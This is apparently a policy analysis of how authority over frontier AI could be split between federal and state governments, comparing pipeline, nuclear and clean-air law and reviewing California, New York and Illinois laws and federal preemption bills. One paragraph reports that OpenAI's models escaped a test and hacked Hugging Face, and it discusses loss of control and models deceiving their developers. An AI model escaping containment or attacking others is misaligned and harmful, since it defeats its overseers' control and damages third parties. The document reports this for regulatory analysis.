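| **What the split follows** | Function: the EPA sets limits for the air, states decide who must cut | Product: federal rules everywhere, with an exception for California | Hazard: the NRC keeps reactors, states take most other uses | Geography: PHMSA keeps lines that cross state borders, states take the rest |
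| **Who writes the standard** | EPA for the air, mostly states for each plant | EPA, and California with a waiver | NRC, and states adopt matching rules | PHMSA, and states adopt its rules |
| **May states exceed it?** | Yes | Only California, though others may copy it | Depends on the rule | On local lines only |
| **How a state gains authority** | EPA approves its plan | EPA grants a waiver | Governor and NRC sign an agreement | State certifies itself every year |
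| **How it loses authority** | EPA imposes a federal plan | EPA withdraws the waiver or Congress cancels it | Governor hands the work back, or the NRC suspends or ends the agreement | PHMSA rejects the certificate |
| **Who pays** | The state, with fees from large polluters | California, since a waiver brings no money | The state, largely from licence fees | PHMSA pays up to 80%, the state pays the rest |
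| **How it has failed** | Years of delay, worst for smoke that crosses borders | Permission that changes with the president | Staff shortages, and an NRC licence for a fake company | Weak checks on California before San Bruno, and federal rules years late |

In air pollution, nuclear materials and pipeline law, a federal agency has legal power over the companies, but no agency has specific authority over what AI models can do. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out this gap and adds that an agency that tried to approve models under an older law would run into the "major questions" doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts want clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used it in 2022 to stop the EPA from making power companies shift to cleaner sources of energy. So Congress would have to create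 a federal power over AI models before it could share that power with the states.

### No obvious border

Pipeline law divides authority by whether a line crosses a state border, but *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025) argues that the training of a frontier model can't be divided by state. A single training run uses data, files and computers from around the country, so a rule on training in one state changes the product in all of them. Frazier contrasts this with pork. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California keep a law that sets conditions for raising sows if farmers want to sell the meat there. Farmers could keep the pigs they raised for California apart from the others, but a developer can't train a separate part of a model for California. If Frazier is right, every frontier model would count as interstate, and a statute built like the pipeline law would bar the states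 from regulating frontier models, even with rules identical to the federal ones.

That argument is persuasive for training but much less so for what happens afterwards. A developer can add a filter or a user warning in one state without retraining the model, and reporting an incident to a state requires no change to it. Data centres also stay in one place. The Constitution leaves room for such state rules. Rubenstein thinks that a state law that burdened only out-of-state developers would almost certainly be struck down for discriminating against interstate commerce, but that a law that treated all developers alike would not fail on that ground.

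### Too few companies to practise on

Indiana's four radiation specialists oversee 213 licences. By contrast, probably fewer than a dozen companies in the world train frontier models, and most states have none of them, so a state AI specialist might read a few reports a year and never see a serious incident. In 2024, Ball and Rozenshtein, in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, doubted that even California, with a $60 billion deficit and state pay scales, could hire the staff to oversee the industry.

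In this respect a frontier developer looks more like a reactor operator than a hospital with a radiation therapy machine. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the NRC keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear plant, a level of attention most states couldn't match. Congress never shared the regulation of reactor safety with the states.

But a regulator can easily get too close to a small industry, as California's utility commission did with PG&E. A federal office that dealt with the same few developers every week would face the same temptation. Rubenstein suggests letting federal and state officials enforce the same federal statute, so that if companies win over one, the other can still act. State attorneys general already enforce some federal consumer and environmental laws this way. They wouldn't need to know how to test a model to prove that a company had hidden an incident.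 So although the lack of practice is a good reason not to set up fifty state testing offices, it is a poor argument against state enforcement.

### Rules that must change in months

It can take six and a half years for a Clean Air Act plan to bind an unwilling state, and agreement states normally have three years to adopt a new nuclear rule. Bullock (2025) observed in *AI Federalism* that three years before he wrote, the public had not yet seen ChatGPT. State legislatures can't easily keep up with AI's pace either, and the one in Texas holds a regular session only every other year.

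Pipeline law avoids most of this delay because a new federal standard binds local lines directly until the state adopts it. A federal standard for AI evaluations could apply directly in the same way. But the federal government is sometimes slower than the states. Nine months after the San Bruno explosion, California ordered companies to test their old gas lines, while PHMSA took until 2019 to write its rule. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, sees protection against such federal inertia as a main attraction of federal minimum standards that states can exceed.

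Acting fast also has risks. Ball and Rozenshtein argue that developers commit money years ahead, so a bad state rule could do lasting harm even if Congress displaced it later. Frazier adds that laws are hard to repeal, and wants state rules on model development to expire after 18 months. Expiry dates seem sensible, but the argument for them applies at least as strongly to federal law, which Congress finds very hard to amend.

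### Tests that are partly secret

Some of what testers know about biological, chemical and cyber weapons is classified. Ball and Rozenshtein object that state legislators must weigh safety against national security without seeing the intelligence. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) makes a similar point about state regulators and wants federal experts to do the highly technical reviews. He is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and his company would prefer one tester to several. Still, testing for dangerous weapons knowledge requires people who know what would help a weapon-maker, and the federal government has far better access to them. The NRC likewise keeps its national security powers in every agreement state.

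A state can use a test result without seeing the test questions, though. A federal laboratory could tell the state which model it tested, when, and whether the safeguards held. State officials can also get security clearances through a programme set up by a 2010 executive order. And most of the requirements in the state bills that Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed, such as publishing safety information and protecting whistleblowers, would not involve secret information.

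The drawback of keeping the tests federal is that a state would have to trust the result without being able to check whether the test was any good. PHMSA had the same problem with California's pipeline programme, because it mostly saw the paperwork.

### Which statute to copy

Cars are a closer match for frontier AI than factories are, because makers sell the same product everywhere. The politics look similar too. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that carmakers opposed California's first emission limits and, after losing, argued that California was a special case that other states need not follow. Carmakers asked for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules. OpenAI now favours what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until Congress adopts the common version. He says California, New York and Illinois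 have done so, and warns other states against adding much.

Air pollution law allows a second standard for cars, and that part of it doesn't fit frontier AI. Carmakers can build one version for California and another for everyone else, and the industry has adapted to doing so. A developer can't train a separate version of a model for one state, so an exception for that state could become the national rule.

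The nuclear split by hazard avoids this. The federal government would regulate model development, as it regulates reactors, and the states would govern how schools, hospitals and police forces use AI. Frazier, Ball and Rozenshtein all draw roughly this line, and Fu and Phillips-Robins call it a natural place to start. Ball and Rozenshtein admit that it is blurry in places. If a state barred AI therapy products from discussing suicide methods with children, a clinic could stop using a product that did so, but only the developer could change how the model answers. Frazier would have judges ask whether a law demands changes to the model itself, and how far its effects reach beyond the state. Judges would be deciding these questions case by case for years, as they have with state laws on uranium and reactors.

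Frazier's version has a much bigger problem, which is that it would leave model development with no safety regulator for three years. His draft bill would bar states from licensing developers or requiring safety tests of advanced models, and it would give CAISI no regulatory power of its own. By contrast, when nuclear law kept the states out of reactor safety, a federal commission was licensing reactors. Congress has sometimes deregulated on purpose, as with air fares, but Bullock points out that it did so for a narrow subject it understood well.

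Others would copy the rules for factories. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, cites the Clean Air Act's floor as a good model. Hung would have federal law require accountability, non-discrimination and explainable decisions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, would coordinate, and the states would add their own rules. His examples are mostly local, such as a facial recognition tool that might have to meet different legal expectations in Boston and Phoenix. A floor suits those cases well, but it would do much less to protect a frontier developer from fifty different sets of added state rules.

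Ball has changed which state laws he wants Congress to displace. In 2024, he and Rozenshtein wanted it to displace state rules on models and leave most state rules on AI use in place. His later proposal, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would create a federal transparency rule for developers. In exchange, it would block, for three years, state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Bullock likes the proposal's precision but thinks that "mental health" is too broad and that two years might be a better limit than three.

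Rubenstein thinks a large cooperative programme is unlikely soon, and proposes smaller ones rather than choosing one statute. Besides shared enforcement, Congress could pay for AI safety testing by states or cities, or link the "sandboxes" in which some states let companies try out AI products under relaxed rules. He expects states to resist or reinterpret any programme they join, and sees some good in that, because a state that can't make a federal standard work exposes the standard's flaws. This is probably true for sandboxes, but it is less comforting for catastrophic risk, because one state's resistance could cause harm in another.

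### A waiver open to every state

Frazier's draft also contains the proposal closest to California's car waiver. Any state could ask the Commerce Department, acting through NIST and CAISI, for permission to enforce a rule on model development during the three-year ban. The state would have to study the rule's effects and publish the results. Officials would normally decide within 90 days of the end of public comment. They could suspend a waiver that did serious harm to the national interest, and out-of-state companies could sue if a state went beyond the waiver's terms.

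Frazier's draft would let any state seek a waiver, which seems fairer than favouring the state that started first, but its conditions are far stricter than those for cars. The EPA must grant California's request unless one of three grounds for refusal applies. Under Frazier's draft, a state must meet five criteria, one of which is that the rule has only a minimal effect outside the state. Frazier himself says a state can't regulate training without changing the model for everyone, so training rules, which most need a waiver, are the least likely to get one.

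The waivers would also last only 18 months at a time, and all would end after two terms, when the three years are up. Rubenstein warns that renewals give a president leverage over the states. The Obama administration used renewals to press states to adopt the health insurance exchanges it wanted, and the Trump administration then used the same process to let states depart from those exchanges. California's waivers proved fragile even though they have no fixed expiry date.

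### Approval, money and withdrawal

A federal body that approves state AI offices would need criteria for judging them. The NRC had 28 for Indiana. For AI, one criterion might be how many of a state's staff can read an evaluation report and find what is missing from it. CAISI is the obvious candidate to judge the state offices. According to LawAI, a legal research group, a House draft would have CAISI run a system of audits by independent verification organizations, but in that role it would be judging auditors rather than states.

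State oversight would be easier to fund for frontier AI than for pipelines. Suppose an office of five specialists costs $1.5 million a year. Split among Indiana's 213 nuclear licensees, that is about $7,000 each, compared with $250,000 each for six frontier developers. Fifty such offices would cost each developer $12.5 million a year, which the largest could easily afford. Fees could therefore replace federal grants. But PHMSA can withhold grants from a state that oversees pipelines badly, and the federal government would lose that leverage if fees paid for AI oversight. Rubenstein's proposal to pay states that adopt NIST's framework for managing AI risk would restore some of it, at least over states that wanted the money.

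Ending a state's oversight programme would be easier for frontier AI than for nuclear materials because there are few companies to oversee. The NRC would need many more people if Texas gave up its nuclear programme, whereas a national AI regulator would already know the developers whose files it took over from a state office. However, no such regulator exists yet. CAISI can test models but has no power to enforce a state's requirements.

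### When the federal side fails to act

Several of the failures in the table are federal, and their effects depend on whether states may act in the meantime. If the EPA is too slow to object to a factory's operating permit, the state can issue it. If PHMSA fails to write a safety rule for interstate pipelines, no state may write one instead.

The administration's attempt to challenge state AI laws has already produced a delay of this kind. A presidential order told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider, within 90 days of that list, a federal disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state ones. By June 2026 Commerce had not published the list, so the commission's 90 days had not begun, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported. The state laws stayed in force, but if Congress had displaced them first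 and left the agencies to write the replacement, the same delay would have left developers with no rules.

Bullock concludes that Congress should displace state law only to the extent that federal policy replaces it. He also argues that a ban on state rules would make Congress less likely to act, since each side would have less to bargain with. Frazier told a House committee that federal silence on a national issue can't be an invitation for states to act. His worry about one state setting policy for the rest is reasonable, but Congress can override a state law it dislikes much more easily than it can repair the harm from an accident that nobody had the power to prevent.

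California, New York and Illinois have already provided for future federal rules in their frontier AI laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that a developer may follow a federal rule instead of the state's once a state agency has decided that the federal rule is equivalent or stricter. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also breaks state law. This reverses the pipeline arrangement, because the state decides whether the federal programme is good enough.

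OpenAI had asked California for a looser arrangement in August 2025. In a letter quoted by PYMNTS, Lehane urged the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. But the protection would depend on the agreement's terms, and a later administration could let the agreement lapse without California having any say.

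## State frontier AI laws and bills

California did not adopt OpenAI's proposal. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, a federal safety agreement does not by itself excuse a developer from its duties to the state. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the country. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that repeat most of its wording, and all three derive from a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed exactly a year before he signed SB 53.

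### The bill Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely, a requirement known as the "kill switch". The bill also required yearly outside audits and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model had to identify their customers. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of what the developer had spent on computing for the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

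Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill sorted models by size. He argued that a small model built for one purpose could be more dangerous than a large one, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. AI companies had also campaigned hard against it. Newsom then commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and stressed transparency, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

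SB 53 still sorts models by size, using the same 10^26 threshold as SB 1047, so it excludes smaller models however dangerous they are. It drops the duties that could have stopped or changed a release, including the kill switch and the ban on unreasonably risky models, along with the duties on computing companies. Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 therefore explains little of the difference between the two bills. His defenders could fairly reply that a crude threshold does less harm when the duties attached to it are light.

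CSIS found that legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to add a duty to hire outside evaluators, then removed it before the final vote. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill and led to the loss of safety and liability provisions.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed even more. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which the National Law Review describes as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines ran up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for repeat violations, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. The original text, published by the New York State Senate, also covered models made by distillation, which means training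 one model to imitate another. A distilled model can keep much of the original's ability while using far less computing power, so it can fall below the 10^26 threshold. None of the three current laws mentions distillation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on March 27, 2026, according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one that follows California's law almost line by line. It removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they were. It is stricter in one respect,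 since the threshold for a catastrophic risk is now more than 50 casualties instead of 100.

Illinois legislators modelled their law, SB 315, on the other two states' bills, Capitol News Illinois reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and said that Congress "ought to be passing similar legislation".

### The duties all three laws share

The laws use nearly identical definitions. The California text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both define a large frontier developer as a frontier developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's law uses the same figure.

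A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, which safeguards then apply, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models used only inside the company. The developer must follow its framework and review it every year. Within 30 days of making an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

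Each developer writes its own framework. The state can fine a developer for breaking its framework but not for having a weak one, as long as the document covers the ten topics. This gives companies a reason to promise little. If a company promises to delay any model that passes a stated score on a biological weapons test, the attorney general can check whether it did. If the company promises only to consider appropriate safeguards, there is almost nothing to check. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how they approach it, but the stricter wording won't make much difference unless a regulator insists on detail.

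Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A start-up that raised $2 billion from investors, earned $100 million a year and trained a model as capable as any rival's would have to publish the basic facts but neither a framework nor a risk assessment. New York's original bill counted training costs, which are a better guide than revenue to what such a company can build.

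Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This matters because a developer may use its strongest model for months before releasing it. A developer can change the schedule in California by notifying the state, but in New York the office in charge must agree to the change.

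All three laws ban developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must generally explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

### Where the laws differ

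| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | September 2025 | December 2025, rewritten March 2026 | July 2026 |
| **Takes effect** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks start in 2028 |
| **Office in charge** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
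| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| **Power to write rules** | Very limited | Broad | No general power |
| **Whistleblower section** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Fee on developers** | None | Yes | Yes |
| **Local rules** | Barred | No clause | Barred |

The states also set different deadlines for reporting incidents. Only Illinois requires audits, and New York and Illinois require large developers to file statements about their ownership.

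The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for counting as a large developer. California penalised PG&E 1,600 times as much after the San Bruno pipeline explosion. Fines for several violations can add up, and a lawsuit would also damage a developer's reputation, but a company under pressure to release a model before its rivals might well accept a fine of this size.

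In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these fines. Unlike the Clean Air Act, these laws do not let private citizens sue, so if an attorney general prefers not to sue a large local employer, nobody else can enforce that company's framework.

Employees may be the most likely to notice that a company has broken its promises, and the three states protect them differently. California and Illinois ban retaliation against a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger or a violation, but the term includes only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds the same problem is not covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced this limit to late amendments and described critics who had wanted stronger safeguards.

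California's general whistleblower law protects an engineer who reports that their company broke the law, but not necessarily one who reports a danger that breaks no law. Illinois's general law goes further by protecting any employee who tells the government about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. New York's RAISE Act does not address whistleblowing, so employees there rely on the state's general labour law.

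The power to write rules could matter most in the long run. New York's office can adopt rules "as needed" and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more, such as further information after an incident. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change definitions such as the 10^26 threshold, but only the legislature can change them. In Illinois, a state agency will send recommendations to the legislature starting in 2029. New York can therefore keep up with the technology more easily than the other two states, but its requirements may also diverge from theirs without another legislative vote.

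Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden, instead see an emerging patchwork. The first description fits the laws better, since none forbids what another requires, and much of the extra work of complying with all three is filing similar documents with three offices.

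### Three offices and no lawsuit yet

The state offices in charge have little background in frontier AI. California and Illinois gave the work to agencies that mainly prepare for earthquakes, floods and attacks. New York's Department of Financial Services examines banks and insurers and enforces cybersecurity rules on them, so it does have experience finding gaps in companies' risk controls.

New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, nine months after Governor Hochul signed the act and a little over three months before it takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). No one outside New York checks whether the office is ready, whereas Indiana had to show federal reviewers that it had enough trained staff before it could license any hospital's radioactive materials.

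New York and Illinois charge each large frontier developer a proportional share of the cost of running their acts, and Illinois can add any shortfall from earlier years to the charge. SB 53 imposes no fee, so California's work under the act depends on the state budget, and the legislature could shrink that work without repealing the act.

The first accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the act taking effect. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the act by breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Under these laws, such a case depends on how the company worded its commitments.

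On September 30, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told an interviewer that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). By early December he had apparently not sued under the act. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the act's first year, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing it will affect AI governance well beyond the state. That seems right, since the other two laws haven't taken effect and will probably borrow California's interpretations along with its wording.

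New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act from the start. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) describes the unit's job as protecting New Yorkers' safety and privacy from AI harms in general, so it will have to divide its attention between frontier developers and other AI companies.

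In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's law did not cover the hack, and Wiener called that a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This seems to be because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and other damage counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which starts at $1 billion. A model that deceives its own developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

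OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the act it had opposed a year earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the act to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It made the request in the last ten days of the legislative session, which left legislators little time to respond.

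### Cities, federal contracts and Congress

California and Illinois don't want Congress to override their frontier AI laws, but both override local rules. California's SB 53 displaces any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois goes further and makes regulating frontier models an exclusive state power, so Chicago can't use the broad powers of self-government that the state constitution normally gives it. These clauses are sensible because cities are even less likely than states to be able to hire people who can evaluate a model. New York's act has no such clause, so New York City could at least try to write its own rules.

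SB 53 also yields to federal law in advance. One clause suspends the act wherever federal law preempts it, which the Supremacy Clause would do anyway. Another has more effect because it suspends any duty that strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the Defense Department bought a model on terms that barred the developer from disclosing its tests, the developer could probably leave those tests out of its public summary without any vote by Congress. This clause comes closer than anything else in the act to what OpenAI wanted in 2025, but the developer would still have all its other duties.

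When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must align them with any federal definition that fits the act's purposes. The state may also accept a federal rule on incident reports. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the act's text also looks ready for Congress to copy.

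### Bills still pending

Michigan's House Bill 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 have the same basic structure as the enacted laws. Michigan's bill would require outside audits, as Illinois does, while Massachusetts's would only make developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators. CSIS reported in June 2026 that the Michigan bill was not close to passing. Both legislatures' two-year sessions end around the turn of the year, so unless the bills pass within weeks, sponsors will have to reintroduce them in 2027.

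The two newer New York bills, which RAISE Act sponsor Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on May 15, 2026, are more ambitious. *S. 10373* (2026) would require yearly outside checks of whether developers follow their frameworks. *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would require the state's AI office to set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028, strict enough "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review the standards every year. Minimum standards would close the biggest gap in the current laws, which a developer can satisfy with a vague promise.

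S10456 would also bring back, in a different form, much of what Hochul removed two months earlier. The original RAISE Act banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk, and under S10456 regulators would decide what a developer must promise in order to keep the risk reasonable. If the two bills become law, New York's requirements will be much stricter than California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's "national standard" will be New York's. The bills were in committee in June and also lapse at the end of the year. Hochul may have become more receptive since then. Spangler reports that Hochul said in September that the state could require safeguards such as a kill switch.

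Virginia's SB 384 began as a bill to license independent verification organizations, but the version that became law directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how such a system might work (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

### Are the states tightening or undercutting?

The enacted laws seem to be getting gradually stricter. New York started from California's text and added higher fines for repeat violations, a shorter reporting deadline and a regulator that can write rules. Illinois then added yearly audits. Some changes are more lenient, such as New York's omission of a whistleblower section and the extra year Illinois gives developers to write their frameworks, but neither state used the copied text to offer companies clearly better terms than California's.

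Illinois could have adopted weaker rules than the other states through a rival bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. It would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, on conditions that included publishing a safety protocol. A developer could have met those conditions by agreeing to follow European Union rules or by signing an agreement with a federal agency. SB 315 has no such shield, and it preserves people's existing rights to sue.

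The drafts give some evidence of a race to the bottom. California dropped its ban on risky releases and later its provision for outside evaluators, and New York dropped a similar ban and cut its maximum fines by nine-tenths to match California. Konisky and Woods would expect a state in such a race to follow a looser rival like this. But New York went no lower than California, and it could hardly have been trying to keep developers from leaving, since its act covers any frontier model that operates in the state.

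Lobbying explains the retreat better. According to SB 53, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and CSIS concludes that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. The states seem to have settled on what the largest companies were already willing to do.

Three laws in three large states are too few to support firm conclusions. No state has yet advertised lax frontier AI rules, but states without a frontier law have no such rules to relax.

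If lobbying is the main cause of weak laws, a federal floor won't fix the problem, because the same companies lobby Congress. But with several legislatures at work, a proposal that fails in one can pass in another. Companies kept outside checks out of the final texts in California and New York, but Illinois enacted such checks within a year.

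## Federal moves to displace or keep state AI law

No federal statute displaces the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to block nearly all state AI laws, but later proposals would have displaced less and less state law. The main House bills as of December 2026 would leave stricter state laws in force.

### What limits the states while Congress is silent

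Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not unduly burden that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which Frazier contrasts with AI training. California had banned the sale of pork from farms with small sow pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to make most of the changes.

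The pork producers accepted that the law treated farmers inside and outside California alike. They first argued that a state law is invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states, but all nine justices refused to adopt that as a general rule. They also argued that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed its benefits to California, and lost 5–4. The five justices disagreed about why. Some thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections, and others thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden. Justice Brett Kavanaugh counted six justices who wanted to keep the balancing test.

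A challenge to California's SB 53 on these grounds would probably fail. The act treats developers alike wherever they are based and mostly requires them to write and publish documents. The ban on unreasonably risky releases that New York removed from its RAISE Act would have been more vulnerable, because a developer would have had to change its model for the whole country. The ban might still have survived, because preventing mass deaths among New Yorkers is a much weightier local benefit than preventing pigs from being kept in small pens.

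### An executive order without a statute behind it

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

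An executive order can't preempt state law on its own. The task force has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal rule, and the order suggests both grounds. *Ross* weakens the claim that state laws unconstitutionally burden commerce, and there are hardly any federal rules on frontier models for a state law to conflict with.

A free speech claim might do better. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and similar content. An AI developer could likewise argue that a state can't force it to publish its opinions about the risks of its product. The argument is weaker for AI because test results and safety procedures are mostly facts. The same argument would apply equally to a federal transparency law, so winning on this ground would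 make it harder for Congress to write a replacement.

The funding condition has different weaknesses. It applies to the $42 billion broadband programme that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access, and the order withholds only the money a state has left after paying for its networks. The broadband statute contains no condition about AI laws, so the order may fail the requirement in *South Dakota v. Dole* that conditions be clear. The sums are also modest for the states that matter most. California's whole share is about $1.9 billion, well under 1% of its annual budget.

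The order did not stop the larger states. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed its frontier law the following summer. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, asked Governor Ned Lamont in May 2026 to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The order may still have discouraged smaller states, but it is hard to count bills that legislators never introduced.

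### The moratorium and the three-year freeze

Before the order, Congress had tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all laws regulating AI for ten years. To fit the Senate's budget rules, senators turned this moratorium into a condition on new broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025, but the executive order later revived the idea of a funding condition without a vote in Congress.

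The House version included no federal safety rules for AI, as if Congress had banned state safety rules on interstate pipelines without giving any federal agency power to regulate those pipelines. The House version was also worded as a bare ban on state law, which could have drawn a lawsuit under *Murphy*, the sports betting case.

In a legislative framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the framework but warned that an overly restrictive approach might lead to lawsuits.

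The debate changed the following month, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a marked shift among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and had mainly tried to preempt state safety laws.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which offered federal safety rules in exchange for a freeze on state ones. Large frontier developers, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue, would have had to meet new federal requirements, including transparency and reporting of critical safety incidents, according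 to the Future of Privacy Forum. The draft would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could displace all three state frontier laws.

The sponsors explained their reasons in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in Bloomberg Government. They called many of the state efforts "serious work" but argued that AI's risks cross state lines and that a federal law would last only if both parties wrote it.

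The draft divided authority roughly as nuclear law does, but much of its federal system did not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that nobody had developed the evaluation methods or certified the assessors the draft relied on. If preemption took effect before these were ready, there could be a period with no working rules. If state laws were frozen for three years and the federal regulator took two years to get started, federal oversight would replace them for only one year.

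Advocacy groups disliked the exchange. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that oversight would fall largely to a federal government that had "repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections" (*Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because it displaced so much state law.

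### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

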